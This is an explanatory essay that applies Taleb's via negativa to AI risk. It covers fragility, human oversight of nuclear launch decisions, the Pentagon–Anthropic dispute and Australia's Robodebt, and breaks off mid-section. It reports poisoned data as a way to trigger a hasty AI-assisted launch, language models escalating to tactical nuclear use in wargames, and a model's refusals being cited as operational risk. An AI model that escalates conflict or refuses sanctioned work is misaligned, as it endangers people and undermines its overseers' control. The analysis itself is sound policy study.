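# Via negativa applied to AI: which fragilizing practices to remove

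## What via negativa means and how to recognise a fragilizing practice

In writing on risk, via negativa means improving a system by removing something harmful. The Latin phrase ("the negative way") comes from a theological tradition that held God to be beyond description and so stated only what God is not. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former trader who became a professor of risk engineering, borrowed it for Book VI of *Antifragile* (2012). Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* uses smoking as an example, arguing that effort should go into stopping it because nobody is likely to find a medicine that does as much good as smoking does harm.

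Most proposals for making artificial intelligence safer add something, such as a monitor, a test before release or a duty to report. These safeguards leave the underlying practice in place, whereas a removal ends the practice or a connection, permission or component it depends on. Candidates for removal in AI include letting software decide without a person, placing it inside systems where one fault quickly sets off the next, cutting the spare staff who would deal with a failure, and giving AI agents open access to outside computers. AI agents are AI systems that take actions through software tools over many steps. Whether any of these practices should be removed depends on whether it is fragilizing, meaning that it makes the system around it more fragile, and on what it is compared with, which is harder to decide.

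### Why taking away might be safer than adding

Taleb's central argument in *To Stewart Brand* (2013), an open letter to the president of the Long Now Foundation, is that nobody can predict what a new element will do in a complex system, but people can predict what will happen when a recent one is removed, because they have already seen the system run without it. His examples are smoking, carbon pollution and carbohydrates in the diet. Because the effects of a new element are unpredictable, he argues that whoever introduces it must show that its errors do not spread, and that whoever objects to it need not prove harm.

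Tobacco is a better example than fossil fuel. Whole populations lived without tobacco, and a smoker who quits loses little that he needs. People also know what the climate was like before heavy industry, but billions of people now depend on fossil fuel, and nobody has seen a population of that size live without it. So the prediction is reliable for the harm that removal ends, but much less reliable for whatever has come to depend on the thing removed.

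A related argument is Taleb's view, quoted by Farnam Street, that "we know a lot more about what is wrong than what is right". jacktlab's blog essay *Antifragile* explains why. A single black swan refutes the statement that all swans are white, while a million white ones cannot prove it. Similarly, a few cases can show that a drug has an unacceptable side effect, but a hundred patients who seem healthy cannot show that it has none. For a technical system, this means that we learn more from one accident than from a long period without any.

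The term iatrogenics also comes from medicine, and means harm done by an intervention that was meant to help. jacktlab's example is rofecoxib, an anti-inflammatory drug sold as Vioxx. It relieved joint pain, but by the essay's figure it caused at least 88,000 cases of serious heart disease before it left the market. A patient with mild pain could not have predicted the heart disease, but he could have compared the possible benefit with the possible harm. The benefit was limited to relief from mild pain, while the harm had no such limit, because the drug was new and the body is complicated. Taleb is suspicious of giving drugs to healthy people, but he accepts experimental treatments for dying patients, because these can hardly make things worse and might save them.

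Safety measures are interventions too, so they can cause iatrogenic harm. A program that monitors other programs needs access to them, and an attacker who takes over the monitor gains that access. Monitoring can still be worthwhile, but a comparison between a practice with a safeguard and no practice at all has to include an estimate of the safeguard's own risks.

### Fragility as a harm curve

A fragile thing suffers more than proportionally as shocks grow. In Taleb's letter the illustration is a fall: ten metres hurts more than ten times as much as one metre. Taleb and Douady (2012), in *Mathematical Definition, Mapping, and Detection of (Anti)Fragility*, turn this into an inequality. Write h(x) for the harm from a shock of size x. The thing is fragile if, for n greater than 1,

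h(nx) > n · h(x)

up to the point where it breaks. One shock of size nx then does more harm than n separate shocks of size x. (Taleb and Douady count harm as a negative number, so their inequality points the other way.) On a graph with harm on the vertical axis, the curve gets steeper as it goes.

It follows that variation adds harm even when the average load stays the same. Suppose harm is the square of the load. A steady load of 10 gives a harm of 100. Loads alternating between 5 and 15 also average 10, but they give harms of 25 and 225, which average 125. Loads alternating between 0 and 20 give an average harm of 200. In general, a load that alternates between m − d and m + d gives an average harm of m² + d². An engineer who looks only at the average load will miss the d² of harm that the variation adds.

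Taleb and Douady build a test on this. They move a quantity that the system depends on up and down by the same amount, average the two results, and divide by the result in the middle. A ratio of 1 means a straight line. In the example with loads of 5 and 15, the ratio is 1.25. Their own example is a government that forecasts a deficit of 200 billion, assuming 9% unemployment. At 8% the deficit would shrink to 75 billion, and at 10% it would grow to 550 billion. The average is 312.5 billion, so the forecast understates the deficit by 112.5 billion only because it treats unemployment as fixed.

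The same procedure works on a bank that reports its losses for a 15% fall in the stock market. An analyst also gets the figures for falls of 10% and 20%, and checks whether the larger fall adds more to the losses than the smaller one takes away. Dexia, a bank Taleb and Douady mention, got into distress a few days after passing a stress test. For an airport, the analyst compares travel times with traffic 10% higher and 10% lower. If the extra traffic adds far more time than the lighter traffic saves, Taleb and Douady call the airport overoptimized.

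Behind this shortcut stands a definition in terms of probability. Take the distribution of a system's outcomes, with a centre Ω and a breaking level K somewhere below it. Let s be the average shortfall below the centre, and let ξ be the part of that shortfall that comes from outcomes worse than K:

s = ∫ (Ω − x) f(x) dx, from −∞ to Ω

ξ = ∫ (Ω − x) f(x) dx, from −∞ to K

Fragility at K is the derivative ∂ξ/∂s, which measures how fast the expected loss in the disaster zone grows when ordinary downside variation increases slightly. Taleb and Douady prove that a system whose response bends downward among the bad outcomes, and is straight elsewhere, is more fragile than the source of stress acting on it, provided that K is far enough out. The up-and-down test therefore doesn't need probabilities, because anyone who can observe the bend can infer the exposure to disaster.

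The test has limits that matter for AI. It needs one number for the load and another for the harm. An airport has both, but for an AI agent, the load might be the number of actions per hour or the number of computers within reach, and somebody would have to guess at the harm. Fragility also depends on the breaking level, so one system can be more fragile than another when that level is near the centre and less fragile when it is far out. Most seriously, Taleb and Douady concede that their test cannot detect an error that comes from leaving out a variable, so it would miss a failure that nobody has thought of. They also claim that the test outperforms all the usual measures of risk, but this claim appears in a list of remarks without an accompanying comparison on data.

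They also argue that almost everything that still exists must have a steepening curve. The earth has some 8,000 tiny earthquakes a day, and a coffee cup would have broken long ago if each one damaged it in proportion to its size. This reasoning works for objects that have already survived many small shocks. A system that engineers switched on last year hasn't yet been tested this way, so small steady errors may be damaging it as surely as one large shock would.

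### Coupling, slack and the person at the controls

Tight coupling tends to steepen a system's curve. Parts are tightly coupled when the link between them is so direct and fast that a failure in one reaches the others before anyone can step in. The sociologist Charles Perrow made the term central to his argument that societies should give up some technologies altogether. *The Precautionary Principle*, a 2014 working paper by Taleb, Read and colleagues, explains the effect statistically. Failures largely average out when many parts fail independently, but when the parts depend on each other, the averaging stops and one failure can account for most of the damage. The paper's example is the financial crash of 2008. Firms had grown more interdependent over the preceding decades, and the calm of those years misled those who judged the risk from past data.

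The other feature is a lack of slack. Slack is time, staff, skill or capacity that is idle in normal conditions and available when something goes wrong. jacktlab describes the bet a manager makes by cutting slack. If removing a duplicate part raises output by 10%, that is the most the manager can gain. But if the remaining part then fails, output falls by much more than 10%, possibly to zero. Taleb and Douady's airport test is in effect a test for slack, since an airport with spare runway time can handle 10% more traffic with little delay.

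People often supply both the slack and the looseness. A system with a human in the loop cannot act until a person approves, whereas a system with a human on the loop acts by itself but can be stopped by a person. If the operator is distracted or overwhelmed, the first system waits and the second carries on. A human on the loop therefore protects only if she notices the fault and acts before the damage has spread, and tight coupling removes the time to do this. A human in the loop avoids this weakness, but she will start approving requests by reflex if they arrive faster than anyone can read them.

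### Removed, compared with what?

One objection to via negativa is that taking people out of a decision is also a subtraction. A company that replaces its claims officers with software removes delay, wages and much human error, and a regulator who orders the software removed has to add officers. Cutting idle staff is also a subtraction, yet it makes the company more fragile. The instruction to remove what is harmful therefore gives no guidance until someone names a baseline, the earlier state of the system against which a change counts as adding or removing.

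jacktlab, who finds this part of Taleb's book less convincing than the rest, presses a version of the same point. How does anyone know that the part they are taking out did not serve some hidden function, as a backup for instance, whose loss will bring everything down?

Taleb's answer, the best one available, is that the baseline is whatever has survived for a long time. He bases this on the Lindy effect, the tendency of things without a natural lifespan, such as books or institutions, to have a longer future the longer they have already lasted. For example, if lifetimes follow a Pareto distribution with exponent α greater than 1, the expected further life of something aged t is t/(α − 1), which equals its current age when α is 2. Long survival is evidence that something copes with shocks, including shocks nobody recorded, and a newcomer has no such record. On this view, the claims officers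 are the baseline and the software is the addition, so taking out the software counts as removal, whatever the company's announcement calls it.

This works for decisions that people made for generations and only recently handed to machines, but it is weaker in several other situations. Survival shows only that a thing is good at surviving. Parasites and diseases, as jacktlab points out, have lasted as long as we have. The record may also be too short for the danger. Thirty years without a disaster are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a yearly chance of disaster of nearly one in ten. It may also be impossible to return to the old state, because the officers have left and the number of claims has tripled.

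The answer fails outright for a technology with no settled earlier state. An AI agent that can send messages and run programs on outside computers is one example. There was no long earlier period in which agents lacked such access. There were chatbots for a few years, and before them people did the work by hand. Cutting the agent's access restores a known condition if the baseline is the chatbot, but it is a new restriction with unknown effects if the baseline is an agent that has had access since its first release. If the baseline is manual work, even an agent without access is an addition. We cannot use survival to choose the right baseline, because neither the chatbot nor the agent has existed for long.

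Anyone who calls a change a removal therefore has to say which arrangement is the baseline and whether anybody can still run it. Where no such arrangement exists, the case for ending a practice must rest on the shape of the harm alone, because it can't rely on people already knowing what comes next.

### Why removal rarely comes to mind

Even where the baseline is clear, people tend not to think of taking things away. *People systematically overlook subtractive changes* (Adams, Converse and colleagues, *Nature*, 2021) reports eight experiments on this. In one, described in Science News' *People add by default even when subtraction makes more sense*, the researchers offered 197 people on a university quad a dollar to stabilise the roof of a Lego structure so that it would not crush a figurine below. The roof rested on a single block at one corner of a wide pillar. Each added piece cost ten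 cents, so the cheapest solution was to remove the block and let the roof sit directly on the pillar.

Of the 98 participants who heard only about the cost of adding pieces, 40 (41%) found that solution. The other 99 heard one more sentence, which said that removing pieces was free, and 60 of them (61%) found it. Both groups had an incentive to subtract, so the most likely explanation is that many in the first group never considered it. Across the experiments, people were also more likely to miss a subtraction when they had only one attempt or when the researchers made them attend to something else at the same time.

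The later evidence is mixed. Fillon, Girandola and colleagues (2022), in *People systematically overlook subtractive changes (2021)*, repeated and extended part of the work. Their participants produced 1,155 additive ideas and 297 subtractive ones, and FORRT's atlas of replications records the attempt as successful in its entry *People systematically overlook subtractive changes*. Juvrud, Myers and Nyström (2024), in *People overlook subtractive changes differently depending on age, culture, and task*, confirmed the result only in part. They tested 58 adults and 58 children on a Lego task, a grid of tiles to be made symmetrical, and a new computer game. With neutral patterns on the grid, adults showed no preference for adding. Swedish adults subtracted more often than Americans. In the game, people who had just opened several doors by removing a block then looked for blocks to remove. The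 sample is small, but the results suggest that overlooking subtraction is a habit people can change with practice.

The experiments did not study institutions, where failing to think of removal is only part of the problem. Hal Arkes, a researcher on judgement who took no part in the study, told Science News that leaders who add people and money make friends, while "subtraction has serious downsides". A safety team that thinks of removing a connection still has to deal with the colleagues who use it. The experiments do support the simple precaution of explicitly listing removal as an option before anyone starts designing safeguards.

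### What Taleb and others have said about AI

Taleb's reported remarks on AI concern markets. In January 2025 the chip maker Nvidia lost 17% of its value, $589 billion, after the Chinese company DeepSeek showed a cheaper way of building AI models. Fortune (2025) reported his warning that future falls could be two or three times as large. In February 2026 he told Bloomberg that the rise in AI shares depended too heavily on a few firms and that software companies might go bankrupt, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Boom Nearing Its End*. These remarks are about fragility, but they don't propose removing AI from anything. Other people have applied via negativa to the design and use of AI systems, and their arguments have to be judged on their own merits.

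Researchers who apply Taleb's work to AI safety have mostly used ideas other than via negativa. Jin and Lee (2025), in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, build on antifragility, his word for things that improve under stress, as an immune system does after a mild infection. They object to declaring an AI system safe after testing it once against a fixed set of problems. They want developers to keep exposing systems to rare and difficult events under controlled conditions after release, so that something is learned from each failure. Their programme of stress tests and continuous monitoring only adds to existing safeguards, which they say explicitly should stay.

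Jin and Lee's mathematics is still relevant to removal. They compare the best course of action in the real environment with the one that looks best in the system's distorted picture of it, and they treat a large gap in value between the two as a catastrophic failure. The gap is always zero when there are only two possible states or only one step, but with at least three states and two steps, one can construct a distortion that leads to catastrophe. They conclude that such failures are inevitable in complex settings, but the theorem shows only that a fatal distortion can exist, not that every system has one. Their remedy is to correct the picture. The zero-gap cases suggest that shortening the chain of steps or making the worst states unreachable would also make the distortion matter less, though they do not pursue this. The theorem covers only the extremes and does not show that the gap narrows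 smoothly in between.

Stress and removal also suit different dangers. Learning from failure requires being able to recover from it, so Jin and Lee propose simulations and small trials. Removal suits dangers where the first real failure could be irrecoverable, because exposure to them would not teach us anything in time.

### Four questions to put to a practice

Most parts of the following test come from Taleb and his co-authors, but the combination is original to this reference, and nobody has validated the test.

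1. Does harm grow faster than load?
2. Can the damage spread, or is it irreversible?
3. Is the practice recent enough that people know what life without it is like?
4. What does removal cost?

Rofecoxib shows how to weigh the answers together rather than add them up as a score. The drug harmed only the patients who took it, but the harm was often irreversible. Because it was new, doctors knew exactly what life without it was like, and withdrawing it mostly meant that patients' joint pain returned. These answers make a strong case for removal even without knowing the shape of the harm curve.

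Spread and irreversibility matter most. Taleb, Read and colleagues reserve their strict precautionary rule for harm that is both systemic and irrecoverable, and accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis for everything else. They reason that even a small risk of ruin accumulates with repetition. If each exposure carries an independent chance p of ruin, the chance of ruin over n exposures is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at one in ten thousand, the chance is 63% after 10,000 exposures and more than 99% after 50,000. A person who takes such a risk once a year can ignore this accumulation, but software that takes it thousands of times a day reaches 10,000 exposures within days.

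They also treat ruin as an infinite harm that no benefit can outweigh. But if removing a system could conceivably lead to ruin too, both options carry infinite expected harm and the argument can't choose between them. The harm from removal therefore has to be estimated, including the loss of any protection the practice provided without anyone noticing.

That estimate can also be for a partial cut. When harm is the square of the load, cutting the load from 10 to 5 reduces the harm from 100 to 25, which is three quarters of the benefit of removing the load entirely. Removing the rest may well sacrifice more value for the remaining quarter, since people give up their least valuable uses first. A partial cut can therefore be the better choice when the harm stays local, but when harm spreads from a single failure, the last open connection may matter as much as the first.

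## Keeping AI out of decisions to use nuclear and autonomous weapons

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites indicated that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty at the satellites' command centre, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He told them it was a false alarm. No missiles arrived, and investigators later concluded that the satellites had registered sunlight reflected off high clouds as rocket exhaust.

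Petrov overruled a system far simpler than modern AI, but his reasons still matter because none of them came from the satellites. He thought a country starting a nuclear war would launch many more than five missiles. He knew the satellite system was new and didn't trust it, and ground radar had not detected anything. In later interviews he admitted he had been far from certain, and nobody knows whether Soviet leaders would have fired if he had confirmed the attack.

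A calculation with invented figures shows how much a separate source of information can help. Suppose that a warning system detects 99% of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one night in 1,000, and that the chance of an attack on any night is one in 100,000. Over 100 million nights, the system would detect 990 of 1,000 attacks and give about 100,000 false alarms, so only about 1% of alarms would be real. If a second, separate system with the same error rates also reports an attack, the probability that the attack is real rises to about 91%. If the second system detects nothing, the probability falls to about one in 10,000.

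These figures assume that the two systems fail for different reasons. If one program processes the signals from both, a fault in it can make both reports wrong at once, so their agreement proves very little.

### Where AI could enter a launch decision

A decision to launch has five stages: warning, assessment, options, order and execution. At the warning stage, satellites and radars pick up a possible attack. A model trained to recognise rocket exhaust might well have rejected the reflected sunlight that Soviet satellites mistook for missile launches in 1983. But nobody has recordings of a real nuclear attack, so developers would have to train the model on simulations, missile tests and space launches, and it could fail on anything these left out.

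Petrov's job was part of the next stage, assessment, in which officers interpret the signals. AI could combine sensor data and intelligence reports into a single estimate. A leader can read one estimate quickly, but it may hide a disagreement between the sources, such as the one between the satellites and the radars in 1983. Staff then prepare options, and AI could draft them, predict how the enemy would respond to each, and rank them. When the leader chooses an option and gives the order, AI could advise on the choice or, if a government allowed it, make it. Crews then carry out the order, and software could pass it on, assign targets and in principle fire without a crew.

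Militaries are attracted to AI in nuclear command and control mainly for its speed. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, describes the American, Chinese and Russian militaries as racing to adopt it so that they can process more information in less time. Kimball expects warfare with AI to leave less time for human judgement, although faster assessments could also give a leader more time to think. Both could happen, because a tool that saves time for one country also lets that country act sooner, which leaves its opponent less time to respond.

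AI also brings new ways to fail. Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that many experts, including former military officials, have warned that false or corrupted data could "poison" these systems and lead to a hasty launch. An attacker could try to cause such a launch by tampering with a data source the software reads, without needing access to the weapons.

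### What governments have promised

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that people will stay in control of their nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association, a research and advocacy group in Washington, lists no statement for Israel or North Korea in its fact sheet *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. The promises differ in how much of the decision they cover. No government has spelled this out, so the last column of the table is an interpretation of the wording.

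| Commitment | What stays with people | Stages covered |
|---|---|---|
| US, UK and France, joint paper, August 2022 | "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | All five |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | "the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Order |
| US Congress, defence act for 2025, section 1638 | "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | Execution |
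| China, white paper, November 2025 | "ultimate responsibility", with weapons under human control | Order and execution |
| Russia, national report, 2026 | A "decisive role" for human judgement | Unclear |
| US, national report, May 2026 | A human in the loop for "informing and executing" the president's decisions | All five |

The 2022 paper and the two national reports of 2026 were written for review conferences of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which is meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The word "informing" is important in the American and allied texts because Petrov informed a decision and had no power to make one. The Biden and Xi statement would not have covered his post. Section 1638 covers even less of the process, since it requires human action to carry out a president's decision but does not address how the president reached it.

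Even the wider wording does not specify what a person has to do. An officer who forwards an AI-written summary without checking it is still a human involved in informing the president. The Arms Control Association finds no agreed definitions or limits for AI tools in nuclear operations, and no active talks among the major nuclear powers on how to enforce the principle. Russia objected in 2024 to putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, arguing that international law does not define them. The objection has some merit, but Russia's own promise of a "decisive role" is no clearer.

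Most of the world's governments have asked for more through the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), known as resolution 80/23. It demands human control and oversight of all nuclear command, control and communications, and urges the nuclear powers to publish policies ruling out AI systems that independently initiate a decision to use nuclear weapons. The Assembly's disarmament committee approved the text on 6 November 2025 by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, and the full Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions.

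Every nuclear-armed state opposed the resolution or abstained, according to *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. The United States, Britain and France are very unlikely to have objected to human control itself, because they had promised it in similar words three years earlier. The American explanation that Klare quotes is about a companion resolution on military AI in general, which the delegation said risked "creating a global governance regime". The United States had voted for a similar text in 2024. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding, so even a government that voted in favour would have judged its own compliance.

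The latest commitment is known only from the US side's description. On 20 November 2026 Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, told CNBC that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Neither The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, from Reuters, nor Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, from Bloomberg, records him mentioning nuclear weapons, although a nuclear launch would surely count as a major military action. A commitment described in an interview is also easier to reinterpret later than a signed text.

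Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a signed joint declaration in Shenzhen on 19 November. The full version in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) has four points, covering UN reform, fuel supplies, the immunity of state officials in international courts, and nuclear war, which the leaders said "cannot be won and must never be fought". None of the four mentions AI, and no clause was lost in translation, since Ozimek (2026), in *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*, reports that the three governments' versions differ mainly in the order of the names. The leaders promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date for it, and Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

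### Why the pledges may remove little

People already make the final decision to launch in every country that has given a pledge, as far as anyone outside those governments knows. The pledges therefore keep the current arrangement and rule out automatic launch in the future. They are worth having because they require governments to give up almost nothing, and a government that has made a public pledge will find it harder to adopt automatic launch quietly in response to a rival that seems to be getting faster.

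But AI could shape most of a decision without making it. Suppose a president is woken at night. A program has estimated a 97% chance that an attack is under way, ranked three responses and calculated that he has six minutes to choose. He reads the first response and approves it. A human was in the loop, since nothing could have happened without his approval. Yet software supplied his picture of the attack, his options and his deadline, and he had no time to question any of them.

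Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but insufficient for much the same reasons. He worries that algorithms will give commanders under pressure menus of responses that omit the more inventive ways out of a crisis. Leaders under stress are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking, and AI systems often sound confident when they are wrong. Petrov resisted a machine's report in 1983, but he knew the machine was new and crude. An officer whose system has been right every day for ten years would have much less reason to doubt it.

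Leaders can ignore the options they are given, and presidents have always relied on other people to prepare them. Military planners have habits and blind spots too, but a president can ask a general why he left something out and can get a second general to disagree with him. If AI prepares the options, that check survives only where other people have worked on the same question separately and still have time to speak.

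In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested how language models act in a nuclear crisis by having three of them (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played each of the others six times and a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games. On every turn, it stated what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the stated one. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games, but all-out attacks on the enemy's homeland were rare. No model surrendered or made a concession, even when it was losing badly. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a fixed end but became much more aggressive when it faced a deadline.

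These results do not predict what would happen in a real crisis. The sample is small, one researcher designed the scenarios, and a model in a game may treat a nuclear strike as just another move. Payne himself argues that such simulations are useful only if researchers calibrate them against how people reason. The models also played leaders, the one role that all the pledges reserve for humans. The games do not show whether a model that never retreats as a player would also leave retreat out of a list of options it drafted for someone else. That would be worth testing before anyone uses a model to draft options, especially the effect of the deadline, because governments can change it.

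### Ending launch on warning

Launch on warning means firing nuclear missiles after sensors report an attack but before the first enemy warhead lands. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and a missile from a submarine near the coast can take much less. After officers detect the launch, assess it and reach the president, he may have only a few minutes to decide.

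Much of the appeal of AI in nuclear command comes from this deadline. A government that did not plan to fire before impact would gain much less from a faster assessment, and it could check a doubtful one by waiting. It would know within about half an hour that an alarm like the one in 1983 was false, because no missiles would have landed. Kimball recommends that the nuclear powers move away from plans for prompt retaliation. He also proposes automated "firebreaks" that would block AI from taking steps towards nuclear escalation, regular reports on the use of AI, and independent audits. These would be added safeguards, and each would have to work during the same few minutes or depend on what officials chose to disclose.

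Supporters of launch on warning answer that it makes a surprise attack pointless. Missile silos cannot move, and an enemy knows where they are. If he expects his opponent to wait, he might hope to destroy hundreds of missiles on the ground, together with the leaders and communications needed to order a reply, but he has nothing to gain if he expects the missiles to leave before his own arrive. Supporters can also point out that no one can verify a promise to wait, since launch on warning is a plan and a set of drills, and that officers could bring it back in a crisis, when doing so would alarm the other side most.

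The strength of this argument depends on what would survive an attack. Missile submarines at sea are very hard to find, and Britain and France, which have no land-based missiles, base their deterrents largely on them. Their experience provides evidence of what happens without launch on warning. The United States also has many such submarines. Its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the government's official statement of nuclear policy, kept the ability to launch under attack but said that the country does not rely on it for a credible response. Russia would lose more by giving up launch on warning because it depends more on land-based missiles. China managed without launch on warning for decades, but the Pentagon believes that it is now moving towards adopting it. Ozimek cites a Pentagon projection that China will have 1,000 warheads by the end of the decade.

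Firing on a false alarm is also a far worse mistake than waiting during a real attack. A country that waits may lose its silos and many of the people who live near them, but it can still retaliate from the sea, whereas a country that fires on a false alarm has started a nuclear war. In the invented example above, a government that fired whenever both of its warning systems reported an attack would still be wrong in about one launch in eleven. An alarm is more likely to be real in a crisis, when an attack is more likely, but a false alarm is also more dangerous then because leaders are readier to act on it.

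So for a country with enough submarines at sea, ending launch on warning would remove more danger than a pledge about who gives the final approval, because it would give people the time they need for the pledge to work. The strongest reason for caution is that submarines may not stay hidden. If better sensors, perhaps using AI, made them easy to find, waiting would become riskier, and the deterrence argument would regain much of its strength. The United States could still begin by dropping launch on warning from its own plans without a treaty, since it says its deterrent doesn't depend on that option.

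### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

A major dispute in 2026 about keeping AI out of non-nuclear weapons was over Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon. Anthropic had supplied its Claude models with two limits on their use. In January the Pentagon asked to use them for "all lawful purposes", and Anthropic refused to allow domestic surveillance or lethal autonomous weapons, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Fully autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a person choosing them.

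Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the company's reasons in a public statement on 26 February. He argued that current AI is not reliable enough to run such weapons and would put soldiers and civilians at risk. He did not rule them out permanently, and accepted that they might one day be important for defence. This is a case for removing the practice until the evidence improves, with the burden of proof on those who want to introduce it.

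The Pentagon said it had no wish to use AI in weapons that operate without human involvement, but it objected to a supplier making that decision. Fox News quoted the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, as saying that military authority belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". The department also feared that lives could be lost if a model refused to cooperate during an operation, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's summary of the later court ruling. The department cited as evidence Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and a statement by Anthropic that a possible operation would break its terms of use.

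The Pentagon's reasoning is an argument for removal. A component that may stop working at the worst moment makes an operation fragile, and it is safer to remove it in advance than to discover the problem in battle. This is a reason not to rely on one supplier's model for critical work, or not to use a model that might refuse. It is not evidence that a weapon without human control would be safe, or a reason to bar the supplier from unrelated work.

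On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, moved to have the company declared a supply-chain risk and to bar defence contractors from working with it. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) records both orders. The formal supply-chain risk decision followed on 3 March under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the use of each law in a different court.

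The courts have disagreed. On 27 August a federal court in California struck down the designation under the first law, which concerns sabotage by an adversary, and issued a permanent injunction. It also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one. The majority read that law as covering a supplier without hostile intent, while the dissenting judge thought that it, like the first law, required malicious intent. The majority also held that the order resulted from Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not its public advocacy, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain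 Under FASCSA* (2026).

Some of the ruling's factual basis is weak. The government gave up its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivery, and the company had already resolved the refusals the court cited, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The majority considered it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory send updates. Taken literally, that reasoning would apply to almost any company that sells AI to the military.

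Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The Pentagon was already preparing in September to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

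A limit in a supplier's contract is therefore a weak way to keep AI out of autonomous weapons, since the customer can change suppliers, though other suppliers' contracts may contain the same limit. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI says its own Pentagon contracts bar the use of its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems". If OpenAI's description is accurate, the Pentagon can accept such a limit, and its quarrel with Anthropic was at least partly about who gets to interpret it. OpenAI also says it supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses of AI. A law could bind the Pentagon whichever company's model it used.

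## Decisions without a human check: Robodebt and the Überlingen collision

No nuclear war has tested whether a human check on a launch would work, so evidence on removing people from decisions has to come from other cases. Two that predate modern AI have known outcomes, and they support opposite conclusions. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, a government department raised welfare debts without an officer checking them first, and took money from hundreds of thousands of people who did not owe it. Near the German town of Überlingen, two aircraft collided in 2002 after one crew followed a human controller instead of an automatic system.

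### How averaging created false debts

These Australian benefits depended on a person's earnings in each fortnight, which recipients reported themselves. For years, the Department of Human Services had compared these reports with income figures from the tax office. When the two differed widely, an officer read the file, contacted the recipient and could require information from the employer. Officers reviewed about 20,000 such cases a year.

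Robodebt began as a pilot in 2015 and moved to an online platform in September 2016. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, described the main change in a passage reproduced by the lobby group Self-Employed Australia. The department could now treat the tax office's figure as its main evidence and raise a debt without confirmation from the employer or the recipient. Recipients had to supply details to contradict the figure. If they didn't, the system divided the income equally among the fortnights, recalculated the benefit for each one and raised a debt, sometimes with a 10% penalty. Officers had used averaging before, but the system now applied it automatically. Anyone could work through the calculation by hand, and it involved no machine learning.

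Suppose that Mia does casual work at festivals and her full benefit is $500 a fortnight. (Mia and the benefit rates are invented.) She can earn $100 a fortnight before the benefit shrinks, and then loses 50 cents for each further dollar, so it reaches zero when she earns $1,100. In 10 of the year's 26 fortnights she earns $2,600 and correctly receives no benefit. In the other 16 she earns nothing and correctly receives $500 each time, or $8,000 in all, so she owes the department nothing.

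The tax office's record shows only that she earned $26,000 that year. Averaging then gives:

- average earnings: 26,000 ÷ 26 = $1,000 a fortnight
- benefit at those earnings: 500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = $50 a fortnight
- debt: 16 × (500 − 50) = $7,200

With the penalty, the department demands $7,920, almost everything it paid her.

The error arises because a benefit cannot fall below zero. In each fortnight she worked, Mia earned $1,500 more than the amount at which her benefit stopped, and this surplus could not reduce it further. Averaging moved the surplus into the fortnights when she had no income, where it did reduce her benefit. For someone who earns $1,000 every fortnight, averaging gives the right answer, so a trial on people with steady jobs would not have exposed the error. But irregular pay is common. The Conversation cites official figures showing that about 53% of casual workers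 in 2014 had pay that varied from one pay period to the next.

An officer could have learned about the fortnights Mia didn't work by telephoning her employer, but under Robodebt she had to prove them herself. The scheme checked for overpayments as far back as the 2010–11 financial year, so some people needed payslips more than five years old.

### From 20,000 cases a year to 20,000 a week

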